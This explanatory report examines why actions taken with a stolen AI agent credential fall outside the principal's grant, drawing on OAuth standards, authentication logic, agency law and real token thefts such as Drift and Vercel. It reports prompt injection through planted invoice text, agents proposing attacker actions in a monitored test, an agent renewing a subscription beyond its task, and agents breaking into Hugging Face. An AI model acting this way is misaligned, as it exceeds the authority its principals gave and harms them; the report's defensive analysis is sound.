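# Actions taken with a compromised AI agent credential: why they fall outside the original authorisation and why audit records may miss the change

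## What does a person authorise when they let an agent act for them?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions and then carries them out in other computer systems. It may answer mail, book travel or pay bills on behalf of a person or an organisation. The agent sends a credential, such as a token, key or certificate, with its requests to prove that it is allowed to act. If somebody else gains the use of that credential, the other systems may go on accepting it, even though the person authorised only the agent. Exactly what has gone wrong depends on what the person originally agreed to, which is usually more than the credential can encode.

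The principal is the person or organisation that authorises the agent. The grant is the principal's authorisation, which covers who may act, for what purpose, within what limits and for how long. The service, such as a bank or a mail provider, receives the agent's request and carries it out. The authorisation server issues, renews and revokes credentials. The credential contains only part of the grant in a form that a service can check, and that part is the scope.

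*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that writes technical standards for the internet. In the design it describes, a user or another program gives an agent a task. The agent passes the task and its context to a language model, and the model's output selects a tool or service. The agent calls it and returns the result to the model as further context. This repeats until the model or the agent's own code ends it. The software around the model holds the credentials and never gives the model access to them, so an attacker who manipulates the model with planted text cannot make it disclose them.

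Most of the technology for delegating access is older than AI agents. People used to let one program act for them on another by giving it their password, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program had to store the password, typically in readable form, and had access to far more of the account than it needed, with no time limit. The owner could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too, and a break-in at any one program exposed everything the password protected. OAuth 2.0, now a widely used standard, gives each program a separate credential instead. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in to an authorisation server trusted by the photo site and approves the access. The server then issues the printing service its own token,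 so the service never learns her password.

OAuth calls the woman the "resource owner", the printing service the "client" and the photo site the "resource server". *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) applies these roles to AI agents, with the user as the resource owner, the agent as the client and the outside service or tool as the resource server. The term "grant" can mislead because it is used in two senses. Hardt's "authorization grant" is a small credential, such as a code that the client exchanges for a token, rather than everything the principal agreed to. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "grant" more broadly to mean the delegation of part of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions.

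### One payment, from consent to log entry

For example, a firm might let a bookkeeping agent read its invoices and pay its approved suppliers for 90 days. The firm's bank runs the platform that stores the invoices and sends the payments, so the bank is the service. It also runs the authorisation server. The firm's instructions to the agent state the purpose of the work and list the approved suppliers. The scope in the agent's token is much shorter and permits the agent to read invoices and pay up to 5,000 euros for each one.

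The arrangement begins when the agent directs the firm's manager to the authorisation server, usually in a web browser. The manager logs in, reviews the access the agent has requested and approves it. The server returns a code to the agent, which proves its own identity and exchanges the code for tokens. The server has now made two separate checks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that the server has to verify the agent's identity and also establish that a real user intends to delegate these permissions to it.

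The agent comes away with two tokens. The access token opens the bank's platform and lasts 60 minutes. The refresh token lasts 90 days and has a single use, which is to obtain new access tokens. The agent sends it only to the authorisation server and never to the service. The decoded access token contains a handful of fields, which the standards call claims:

| Claim | What it records | In the bookkeeping agent's token |
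|---|---|---|
| "iss" | the server that issued the token | the bank's authorisation server |
| "sub" | the subject, here the principal | the firm |
| "act" | the party acting for the subject | the bookkeeping agent |
| "aud" | the service at which the token works | the bank's platform |
| "scope" | the permitted operations | read invoices; pay up to 5,000 euros each |
| "exp" | the time of expiry | 60 minutes after issue |

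Suppose the agent finds an invoice for 1,200 euros from a paper merchant on the supplier list. It sends the bank a payment order together with the access token. The bank can check the signed token itself, or it can ask the authorisation server whether the token is still active, a procedure called introspection. Either way, the bank checks only that the right server issued the token for this platform, that the token has not expired, and that its scope covers a payment of 1,200 euros. If all three conditions are met, the bank pays.

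The bank then writes a log entry. Kasselman and colleagues would require the entry to include at least the agent's identifier, the principal's identifier if there is one, the resource, the requested action, the decision on it, a time and a reference number. They would also require any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later revocation with its cause. Ordinary logs often record less, sometimes little more than that a payment went out.

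After an hour the bank rejects the access token as expired. The agent sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new access token, with the same scope or a narrower one. Nobody at the firm takes part. An agent that ran around the clock would go through 2,160 access tokens in 90 days from one approval. This design limits the use of a leaked access token to an hour at most, while letting the agent continue long-running tasks, which, as South notes, can outlast the token they started with. But it also means that every payment relies on the consent the firm gave on the first day, until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes it.

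### Impersonation and delegation

The token in the table has separate fields for the firm and the agent, but many real arrangements have no field for the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes impersonation, in which the service can identify only the principal, from delegation, in which it can identify the principal and the agent separately.

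An agent that logs in with the firm's own password or key impersonates the firm. A token that identifies only the firm has the same effect, even if it has a narrow scope and expires quickly, because the bank still appears to be dealing with the firm itself. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it acts as the firm's representative.

In Jones and colleagues' impersonation example, a program gives the authorisation server a token identifying a user with access to orders, a profile and a history. It receives a token for the same user with the same scope, valid for an hour, and nothing in the new token shows who will be using it. In their delegation example, the program submits two tokens, one for the user and one for an administrator who is to act for that user. The new token, also valid for an hour, has the user under "sub" and the administrator under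 "act". The user's original token also contained a "may_act" claim identifying the administrator as someone allowed to act for the user. The authorisation server can therefore check a principal's choice of delegate before it issues a token.

The "act" claim can also record a delegation chain, the sequence of grants from the principal through one or more agents to the one that acts. If the bookkeeping agent passed its payment runs to a second agent, the second agent would appear as the current actor, with the bookkeeping agent nested inside as an earlier actor. Under the standard, the service may consider only the current actor and the token's main claims when making its decision. Earlier actors are included for information.

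Practice lags behind this. South writes that agents often act indistinguishably from their users, and recommends explicit delegation instead. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed string that a program presents to a service, much like a password. These figures are second-hand, so they are best read as a rough indication. The standards are also inconsistent. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identity in a different claim, "client_id", which records the program that requested the token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another draft, notes that existing specifications offer no consistent way to represent the acting party across token types.

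Delegation makes for a better record than impersonation, but the record may not show who is using a compromised credential. The authorisation server adds the agent's name when it issues the token, so the name identifies the agent that the token was issued to, which may not be the party now presenting it. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy, although some designs tie the token to a private key that the agent must also use.

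### What the firm took for granted

The manager who clicked "approve" had more in mind than reading invoices and paying up to 5,000 euros at a time. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu write that authority comes from a role, a contract or a law, with conditions and purposes attached, and that a credential reduces all this to something a machine can process. The credential may confirm that a system can perform a class of actions without capturing the conditions under which the principal allowed them. They therefore distinguish capability, the technical means to do something, from authority, the right to do it. The bookkeeping agent's token gives it the capability to pay any company in the world, any number of times, provided that no single payment exceeds 5,000 euros.

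AI agents widen this gap because their principals tend to authorise a goal. Zhou and Zhang point out that users state what they want done while the agent chooses the operations as it works, and that two routes to the same goal may need different permissions. Kasselman and colleagues call the task the agent's "mission". It is usually stated in ordinary language, and a person or system has to translate it into access requests before the agent asks for a token. Their draft does not specify how to translate it.

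OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) has an example close to the bookkeeping case. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew the subscription so that it can continue its work. Even if the vendor is permitted and the amount is within the limit, the renewal falls outside the task because it commits the company to a new contract. An employee would recognise the new commitment and ask, and conventional software would stop because no rule covers the case. The agent may infer that the renewal serves its task and go ahead. Nobody has stolen the credential and every technical check succeeds, so the gap between scope and grant exists before the credential is compromised.

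What the firm assumed when it consented comes down to five things. The access token holds only fragments of them:

| The firm assumed that | The token carries | The rest depends on |
|---|---|---|
| the agent it chose would be the one acting | the agent's name | the agent keeping sole use of its credentials |
| the agent would follow the firm's instructions | nothing | the agent and the software around it |
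| the agent would act for the stated purpose | the two operations and the 5,000-euro ceiling | the instructions, including the supplier list |
| people would supervise the work and logs would record it | identifiers that a log can copy | the firm's and the bank's own procedures |
| the firm could withdraw its permission | an expiry time | the authorisation server, and how soon the bank learns of a change |

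An agent reads much text that its principal did not write, and it has to use some of it. It can properly take the amount to pay from an invoice, but the invoice cannot authorise it to add the sender to the list of approved suppliers, even if it contains an instruction to do so. Zhou and Zhang make the same distinction more generally, arguing that information an agent picks up during its work can inform a decision without granting any authority. The agent's token is the same whichever text the agent has followed.

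Supervision and logging belong to the governance layer, which is the set of policies, approvals and records an organisation uses to oversee its agents. The firm needs them even when the agent appears to be doing well, because someone has to compare what the agent did with what the firm allowed. Zhou and Zhang note that completing a task does not prove that the agent stayed within its delegated authority. An agent could pay every supplier on time for a month and still have exceeded that authority.

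The firm only partly controls withdrawal. The token contains its expiry time, but it is not updated if the firm decides to end the arrangement on day 30. Bucci and Lu stress that the component that judges each request must be told of the change and act on it. If the bank checks signed tokens by itself, it may be unable to tell that the firm has withdrawn its authorisation until the current access token expires.

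The firm could have set up its grant so that the bank could check more of it. OpenAI recommends starting with a token for the task that reflects the permitted purpose and is bound to both the agent and whoever set the task. It recommends exchanging that token for short-lived credentials, each limited to one resource and one action. The bank could also hold the supplier list and refuse any other payee. Some of the grant would still be hard for the bank to check, because deciding whether the firm really owes a bill takes judgement. In the firm's actual arrangement, the bank has never seen the list, so the list restrains payments only while the agent that received it is the one sending them.

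## Why is an action under a stolen credential outside the grant, even if the credential permits it?

Suppose someone copies the bookkeeping agent's access token and, before the hour is up, downloads all 9,000 invoices that the firm keeps on the bank's platform. The token lets its bearer read any number of invoices and passes all the bank's checks, so the bank sends the files. Nobody at the firm agreed that this person could have them. The credential has been compromised, meaning that someone the principal did not authorise has gained use of it.

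The agent itself might have downloaded the same 9,000 files, for example to check a year of payments against the bills. The two downloads could be identical, with the same token and the same scope, but the firm would have authorised only the agent's. They differ in who acted and for what purpose, which the grant limits even where the scope does not.

A limit such as "up to 5,000 euros each" restricts an agent that the firm has already chosen. A thief has no permission from the firm for the limit to restrict, so staying below it does not make the thief's actions authorised. This holds even if the thief does something the firm would have wanted. Suppose the thief tests the token by paying a genuine bill of 1,200 euros from the paper merchant. The firm owed the money and may well let the payment stand, but it would be accepting a payment that it had not authorised, because nobody it had chosen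 decided to make it.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) formalises a similar structure for AI agents that delegate work to one another. It defines a grant as G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩, where h is the holder, p the purpose, L the kinds of data the holder may carry, O the permitted operations and S the destinations to which data may go. The number d limits further delegation, and r records whether anyone has revoked the grant. The software allows an action only if the actor is the holder, the purpose falls within p, the data, operation and destination fall within L, O and S, and every grant in the chain is still active.

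The bookkeeping agent's token lists the permitted operations. It also sets a payment ceiling, which the formula does not include, and contains the agent's name, but the bank does not check that name against whoever sent the request. The thief's download satisfies O but not h, p or S. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly similarly criticises API keys because they open a service without showing who is using them, for what purpose, or whether the user is the party they were issued to. It was written by someone developing a protocol to fill this gap, who therefore has an interest in the gap being seen as important, but the claim follows from how any copyable credential works.

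### The inference behind the bank's decision

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) develops a logic for decisions like the bank's. It starts from the premise that neither a person nor a distant program can address a computer directly. Every request arrives over a channel, such as a wire or an encrypted connection, and the computer has to work out who made it. The paper uses "principal" for any source of requests, including machines and keys. This report calls these "sources" and keeps "principal" for its narrower meaning.

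The logic needs little notation. "K says s" means that the statement or request s arrived over the channel K. "X ⇒ Y", read as "X speaks for Y", means that if X says something, we may believe that Y says the same thing. The sign ⊃ means "implies". One rule connects them:

(X ⇒ Y) ⊃ ((X says s) ⊃ (Y says s))

If X speaks for Y, then Y also says whatever X says. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) adds the expression "A controls s" for trust. It is short for (A says s) ⊃ s, which means that if A asks for s, the service does it. An access list is a set of entries of this form.

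Lampson and colleagues had encryption keys chiefly in mind, but a bearer token fits the same pattern, since the bank recognises the channel by a secret that comes with the request. Let K be the channel formed by requests that carry the token, A the bookkeeping agent, and s the request to send all the invoices:

| Step | In words | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| K says s | a request for the invoices arrived with the token | true |
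| K ⇒ A | what arrives with the token comes from the agent | false |
| A says s | the agent asked for the invoices | no longer follows |
| A controls s | if the agent asks for the invoices, the bank sends them | true |
| s | the bank sends the invoices | the bank does so anyway |

The reasoning is logically valid, but it has a false premise that none of the bank's checks tests. The bank takes the link between token and agent from the authorisation server, which recorded that link when it issued the token.

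One might object that, within the logic, a theft cannot falsify K ⇒ A, the statement that key K speaks for agent A. Lampson and colleagues' handoff rule lets any source appoint another to speak for it: (A says (K ⇒ A)) ⊃ (K ⇒ A). Once the agent, or a server entitled to speak for it, has said K ⇒ A, the link holds until the statement expires or somebody withdraws it, even if a thief copies the key.

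The objection correctly explains why the bank's system goes on accepting the token. But Lampson and colleagues also say that, to make such a statement, A needs a reason to believe that only A can send messages on K, and the theft destroys that reason. In their usage, "A says s" means that we can proceed as though A had uttered s, whether or not A did. After the theft, the bank can still proceed as though the agent had asked for the invoices, even though the agent did not ask for them.

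The logic can also express what the bank could safely conclude. Lampson and colleagues note that a channel protected by a shared key speaks for the set of sources that know the key. Copying the token adds the thief, T, to that set. Abadi and colleagues write A ∨ T for a group whose only members are A and T. From "K says s" the bank may then infer (A ∨ T) says s, meaning that the request came from the agent or the thief. The firm authorised only the agent, so the agent's access-list entry no longer justifies sending the files. Public-key cryptography does not entirely remove this difficulty, because a public-key channel speaks for whoever knows the private key, including a thief who obtains it.

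The table leaves out the firm, for which the agent is supposed to act. Lampson and colleagues write "A for F" for an agent A acting on behalf of F. The firm declares that it delegates to the agent, and the agent declares that it accepts. They require both statements because both parties should contribute to anything "A for F" does, so both must consent. The agent then makes its requests by quoting the firm. When a thief uses the token, the firm's delegation and the agent's acceptance are real, but the agent contributed nothing to the request.

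Abadi and colleagues leave encryption, timestamps and lifetimes out of their logic, so it does not cover whether a message is recent or a replay. The logic shows which premise a theft breaks, but not when the premise broke.

### Planning for a compromised source

Later work treats theft as something a design must allow for. Fournet, Gordon and Maffeis, in *A Type Discipline for Authorization in Distributed Systems* (2007), call a source compromised when an attacker can exercise its privileges, and they assume that the attacker knows all its secrets. In their model, once a source b is compromised, "b says C" holds for every statement C. Under their standard, an uncompromised part of the system may reach a wrong decision only if that decision logically depends on a compromised source.

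Their example is an online music store. The store's policy allows a download if the user has ordered the song and a separate device, the proxy, confirms that the user is registered. In practice, the user sends the order to the proxy, encrypted with a key the two share, and the proxy sends the store a signed message. An attacker who has the user's key can fake an order from that user. Under the policy, the store already trusts the user about orders, so the designers can only document the risk. An attacker who has the proxy's keys can fake orders from users who never ordered anything. Nothing in the policy suggests that the store trusts the proxy about orders, so the system fails the standard. The designers must either change the protocol or write the dependency into the policy.

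For the stolen token, this method counts every invoice on the platform as requested and every payment of up to 5,000 euros as ordered by the agent. OpenAI's related measure, the "maximum completed effect", is the most serious outcome an agent can bring about before someone else has to make a decision. The firm never required a decision from anyone else, so the thief could make any number of payments during the hour the token was valid.

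Fournet and colleagues attribute every possible statement to the compromised source to measure the worst case, not to assign responsibility. On the reading of Lampson and colleagues given above, the theft breaks the link between the token and the agent. In Fournet and colleagues' model, the statements are still attributed to the source but lose their value. Either way, "the agent says s" is no longer evidence that the agent asked for anything.

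### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of the American rules on acting for someone else. Under section 1.01, agency arises when one person shows assent to another person acting on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. The firm showed no such assent to the thief, and the thief did not consent to act for the firm under its control.

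Actual authority, one of the two main kinds of authority in law, exists under section 2.01 when the agent reasonably believes, at the time of acting, that the principal wishes the act. The belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations" to the agent, which are the words or conduct that conveyed the principal's assent. The opening of section 2.02, quoted in the online law textbook Open Casebook, extends actual authority to action "designated or implied" in those manifestations. The textbook gives the example of a request to repair a car's brakes. The owner hardly needs to approve the use of a half-inch socket, but the request would not extend to opening a laboratory to develop new brakes.

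A thief never has actual authority. The firm gave the thief no permission to act, and the thief knows that the firm would object. What the firm told the agent does not authorise someone who copies the agent's token.

Apparent authority, defined in section 2.03 as a power to affect the principal's legal relations, is harder to rule out because it can belong to "an agent or other actor", which does not exclude a thief. It exists when a third party, here the bank, reasonably believes that the actor has authority and the belief is traceable to the principal's manifestations. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority on the third party's, and that both must trace back to the principal. The bank's good faith is therefore not enough by itself. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction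 for federal courts in the western United States, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent, so a thief cannot create it just by presenting a stolen token.

The bank can reply that the firm's manager approved the agent's access, which led the server to issue the token, and that it could reasonably take this as the firm's word that requests with the token came from its agent. The strength of this reply depends on what the firm conveyed. If the firm's message was to deal with this agent, then the thief caused the bank's mistake. If the firm told the bank to honour anything that arrived with the token, the bank's belief came from the firm, and the case for apparent authority is much stronger.

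A firm can also be liable without having made any manifestation. Section 2.05 covers a third party who suffers a loss by justifiably relying on a transaction it believed was on the firm's account. The firm is liable if it intentionally or carelessly caused that belief, or if it knew of the belief, knew that others might act on it, and did not take reasonable steps to correct it. A firm that discovers the theft on Tuesday and tells the bank on Friday could face a claim over the payments in between. Ending the agent's job may not protect the firm either, because under section 3.11 apparent authority continues for as long as the third party can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority.

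Who is responsible for an action is separate from whether the principal wanted it. A payment made by a thief can bind a firm, or leave it liable, even though the firm never authorised the thief. Statutes on payments and health data add their own rules on loss and proof.

Agency law offers only an analogy for the bookkeeping agent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that AI agents have no legal personality, and Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, observe that the parties to a contract are organisations, while the program that handles the data may be three delegations away from them. The Restatement's test also depends on what an agent reasonably believes, and it is doubtful whether a language model has beliefs in the sense a court would need. The thief, however, is a person or has a person behind them, and can lack authority in the ordinary sense.

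### Five cases

A copied token is only one way for an agent's powers to serve somebody else's ends, and an agent can exceed its grant without any outsider. These cases all use the bookkeeping firm:

| Case | What happens | Assumption that fails | Outside the grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied token | a thief sends requests with a copy of the agent's token | the agent has sole use of its credential | yes, whatever the thief does |
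| Hijacked agent | text planted in an invoice leads the agent to pay an attacker | the agent follows the firm's instructions | yes, because the purpose is wrong |
| Captured instruction channel | an attacker sends the agent orders from the manager's account | orders in the firm's name come from the firm | yes, unless the firm told the agent to obey whoever uses the account |
| Stolen sub-agent token | a thief uses the token of a second agent that handles payment runs | the second agent has sole use of its credential | yes, outside every grant in the chain |
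| Agent exceeds its instructions | the agent renews a subscription nobody asked it to renew | the agent's reading of its task matches the firm's | yes, if a reasonable reading excludes the act |

When a thief copies an agent's token, the original stays where it was and the agent goes on working. Otsuka and colleagues note that a thief can take an agent's credentials without changing the underlying model. The bank then receives requests from two sources under one token. The firm authorised the agent's payment at 10:00 but not the thief's download at 10:01. The agent therefore keeps its authority for its own work after the compromise, and somebody has to judge each request separately.

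A hijacked agent still holds its own credential but follows an attacker's instructions. The bank is right that the agent made the request, but would be wrong to conclude that the firm wanted the payment. Lampson and colleagues write A | F for "A quoting F", and they warn that the quotation does not prove that F said anything, since A "could be mistaken or lying". An agent that has absorbed planted text is mistaken in this way. The bank would probably fare better under agency law here than after a credential theft, because the firm did present this agent to the bank.

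Tran-Truong and colleagues tested agents in this position. In one of their scenarios, a clause hidden in a contract tells a formatting agent to send confidential terms to an outside address. Across 45 attacked tasks, one language model proposed the attacker's action 42 times and another 44 times. The monitoring software blocked every attempt because the actions lay outside the grants it had on file. In a further study of 90 runs over several turns, the rate of leaks fell from 0.844 to 0.20. They also prove that a monitor checking neither content nor quantity cannot prevent a leak to a destination that the grant permits and outsiders can observe. Similarly, the bank's rule on reading does not distinguish nine invoices from 9,000.

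An attacker may capture the channel through which the agent receives instructions. The agent makes the same kind of inference about its orders as the bank makes about its requests. It reasons that the message came from the manager's account and that the account speaks for the firm, so the firm wants the work done. Lampson and colleagues use the example of a terminal that speaks for the user sitting at it. If an attacker sits down at the terminal instead, the agent may reasonably believe that it is obeying the firm. But it has actual authority only if that belief matches what the principal conveyed, and the attacker's message did not come from the principal.

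However, the firm may have told the agent to carry out any order from that account, and taken literally, that instruction also covers the attacker's message. A sensible reader would take it to mean orders that the manager sends, although a firm that writes "any order" has made its position harder to defend. The firm's position is worse if the attacker leaves the account alone and alters the document that the manager reads before approving something. The approval is then real, even though the manager did not understand what it covered. Lee and Lee, who study agents that draft data-sharing policies for people to approve, say they can limit this threat but not eliminate it.

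The firm delegated to the bookkeeping agent, which delegated to the second agent, and neither grant names whoever stole the second agent's token. Under section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent may appoint a sub-agent only if it has authority to do so. If the firm never allowed the bookkeeping agent to pass on its work, the second agent's own payments were already outside the firm's grant before anyone stole the token.

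Splitting the work between agents can reduce what a thief gains from a stolen token. O'Reilly's article recommends an arrangement in which a payer asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to make the transfer. Only the banking agent needs access to the account, so a thief with the bookkeeping agent's token cannot transfer money directly. The thief could still try to get the banking agent to make a transfer, but that payment would also be unauthorised.

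When an agent exceeds its instructions, every step in the bank's reasoning is true. The agent has its own token, nobody has misled it, and it made the request. The problem is that it took its task to include something the firm didn't mean, as with the subscription renewal that OpenAI describes. Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires agents to act only within their actual authority and to follow lawful instructions. But authority includes what the instructions imply, and people can disagree about that. Reading 9,000 invoices might be a sensible way to check the accounts, or it might be grossly excessive, depending on the task.

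An agent may also exceed its grant without any single step showing it. Lee and Lee note that an agent can reach a forbidden outcome through actions that are each permitted, and that a system that judges one action at a time cannot detect the plan. They draw a related lesson from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, which were restrained by the boundary that could be enforced, not by the intended task.

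### When possession counts as authority

A serious objection to the whole argument is that many systems deliberately treat possession of a credential as permission. In a capability system, a program that holds a capability (an unforgeable reference to a resource combined with the right to use it) may use the resource without proving who it is. RFC 6750, the OAuth standard for bearer tokens, uses a similar principle. On this view, the thief did act with authority, because the designers made possession the test. The approach also has advantages. A service does not need to keep a list of users, and a holder can give a helper access without asking anyone.

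Lampson and colleagues remark in a footnote that a capability can be viewed as a source that is automatically on the access list, which is what the objection needs. The bank's list would then contain the token channel K instead of the agent A, and the bank could derive s from "K says s" and "K controls s" alone. This derivation doesn't use the false premise, K ⇒ A, and every remaining step is true after the theft, so the bank is right by its own rules to send the invoices.

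But the shorter derivation shows only what the bank's system permits. It concludes that the bank sends the files, and it includes neither the agent nor the firm. Whether the firm authorised the download depends on the firm's decision, not on the bank's rule. OpenAI makes the same distinction when it writes that "a runtime credential is not task authority". In practice, the bank is unlikely to stop at the shorter derivation. To record that the bookkeeping agent downloaded the files, or to debit the firm because the firm's agent ordered a payment, it needs K ⇒ A again, and K ⇒ A is false.

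A capability system can require more than possession. Tran-Truong and colleagues use capabilities throughout, and their software also requires the actor to be the named holder. This check is only as reliable as the software's identification of the actor. The researchers assume that the attacker cannot forge capabilities, bypass the monitor or take over the machine it runs on.

The argument that a thief acts outside the grant is weakest where the principal meant to authorise "whoever holds this". Suppose a firm creates a link that opens its price list for anyone who has it, and sends the link to its customers. Someone who copies the link from a customer's screen is arguably within the grant, since the firm named no delegate and set no condition on how people got the link. Shared API keys are less clear. A firm that leaves one key in a common folder for "whichever program needs it" has probably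 limited the grant to its own programs, which excludes an outside thief, but it may never have decided whether the grant covers a contractor's agent. The answer is clear only where the principal made a reasonably definite choice of delegate, and many organisations have not done so for their agents.

A firm might have to bear the loss from a payment that was outside the grant if its own carelessness exposed the credential. Suppose a firm mistakenly publishes its agent's token in a file that anyone can read, and someone who finds it uses it to make a payment from the firm's bank account. The firm has not authorised that person, but it was the only party that could have prevented the loss, and the bank could not tell the finder from the agent. The firm may also have agreed in advance that every request under the token would count as its own. In that case the bank can hold the firm to the agreement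 without claiming that the firm wanted the payment.

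## What happened in the known thefts of agent credentials?

The bookkeeping firm is invented, but several organisations have described similar real thefts. The most useful accounts cover four incidents between August 2025 and May 2026, because they come from the affected organisations or their investigators. In each incident, a thief used a credential that a principal had intended for an AI product or agent. The thieves read stored data, looked for further credentials or used AI models at someone else's expense. None of the accounts describes a thief sending payments.

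### The Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors. Many had linked it to Salesforce, the online system where they kept customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for these links. Each company was a principal, Drift was its agent, and Salesforce was the service.

Google's threat intelligence group found that an attacker used the tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). The attacker then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud systems, which Google believes was the main purpose of the theft. Google told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that it knew of over 700 potentially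 affected organisations, though the attacker may have taken nothing from some of them.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) was among the victims and has published a timeline of the attacker's actions in its Salesforce account. The attacker first logged in at 22:14 on 12 August and listed the kinds of records stored there. Over the next two days, they examined how Cloudflare organised its support cases, retrieved some of them, counted its accounts, contacts and users, and looked up Salesforce's limits on requests. Cloudflare believes that knowing these limits helped the attacker avoid attracting attention. Nearly 48 hours later, the attacker returned and counted the cases. On 17 August they logged in from a new address, copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job 24 seconds later.

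Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare learned that its own data had been stolen only when the two companies notified it on 23 August, eleven days after the attacker's first login and six days after the last activity. Cloudflare says they told it of unusual Drift-related activity. In its first notice, Salesloft said only that it had detected a security issue in the Drift application, so the exact sign that revealed the attacker is not public.

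The records did contain signs of the theft. Deleting the export job removed the most obvious trace, but Cloudflare reconstructed the export from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues confirm that the deletions left the logs intact. The same researchers advised other victims to look for unusual activity under the account that Drift used to connect, and to ask Salesforce for the attacker's exact queries. The thief's activity was therefore mixed in with Drift's own and differed mainly in where it came from. Salesloft said on its *Trust Center*, where it posts security notices, that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a known set of network addresses, and it told customers to treat any successful connection with a Drift token from another address as suspect. Some of the attacker's software also identified itself by unusual names, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". Anyone comparing Cloudflare's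 logs with Drift's list of addresses could in principle have spotted the first login on 12 August.

Accounts differ on how the attacker obtained the tokens. A security vendor's article in The Hacker News attributes the theft to "likely" earlier phishing (messages that trick people into giving up access). Mandiant, the Google incident-response firm that Salesloft hired, reached a different conclusion. According to Salesloft, the attacker had access to its account on GitHub, a site for storing program code, between March and June 2025. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens from there. Mandiant dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline.

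Mandiant's version deserves more weight because its investigators examined the systems involved, while the vendor's article gives only a likely explanation. But Mandiant's version does not show how the attacker got into the GitHub account, and CyberScoop noted in its coverage of the September update that Salesloft had not explained this. Phishing could have played a part at that stage, but that is a guess. Either way, the attacker was inside Salesloft's systems for more than four months before the known misuse of the tokens began.

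The first descriptions of the damage were also too narrow. Salesloft initially said the theft affected only customers who had linked Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen support cases, where customers can paste such details when asking for help. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them. The theft of Drift's credential exposed these tokens even though the customers had never given Drift any authority over them.

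### An employee's AI tool

The second theft began with access that a single employee had granted to an outside AI tool. Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications, traced a break-in to the tool, Context.ai, which held an OAuth token for the employee's Google work account. Context.ai said that Vercel was not its customer (The Hacker News, 2026). Vercel itself had apparently made no agreement with Context.ai, even though the token gave access to one of Vercel's accounts.

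The attacker used the token to take over the employee's Google account, which gave access to the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and read customers' environment variables, which are settings that often contain the passwords and keys a program needs to run. Vercel lets customers mark these variables as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading them back, and the attacker obtained only variables without that mark. The employee had authorised an AI tool to use one person's account, but the attacker ended up reading other companies' secrets. Only the first step, taking over the Google account, required the stolen token.

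It is unclear how long the misuse lasted. The security company Trend Micro dates the start of the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February 2026. Context.ai noticed an intruder in its cloud environment in March and blocked the access, but learned only later that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. Blocking an intruder does not disable credentials they have already copied. In its bulletin of 19 April, Vercel did not say when the token was first used, who noticed the break-in, or how they noticed it. Someone using the name of a known criminal group, ShinyHunters, claimed responsibility and offered to sell the data for 2 million dollars.

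Vercel's logs recorded when someone read an environment variable, which allowed the company to revise its first estimate of the damage. It first contacted a limited group of customers. It then used additional signs of the attacker's activity to search network requests and variable reads more widely, and found a small number of other accounts compromised in the incident. It also found a few customer accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated and to have started outside Vercel's systems. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

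### A platform that held other people's tokens

Composio runs a platform that connects AI agents to outside services such as GitHub and Gmail. Developers build products on it, and the people who use those products authorise access to their accounts. Composio then keeps the tokens that grant this access. Because users delegate access to the developer's product, which in turn delegates it to Composio, a theft from Composio can affect people who have never dealt with the company directly.

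On 21 May 2026, Composio (2026) disclosed that an attacker had gained access to some of its internal systems. The attacker first got into an internal agentic tool that monitored the infrastructure and reported faults, then used it to obtain wider access. Composio listed 5,001 leaked GitHub connections, twelve for Gmail and one or a few each for some two dozen other services. Together they made up about 0.3 per cent of its active connections, and some were its own test accounts. The attacker could probably also read a separate store of 5,241 API keys, which developers use to reach Composio itself, but Composio said it did not know whether any particular key had been taken.

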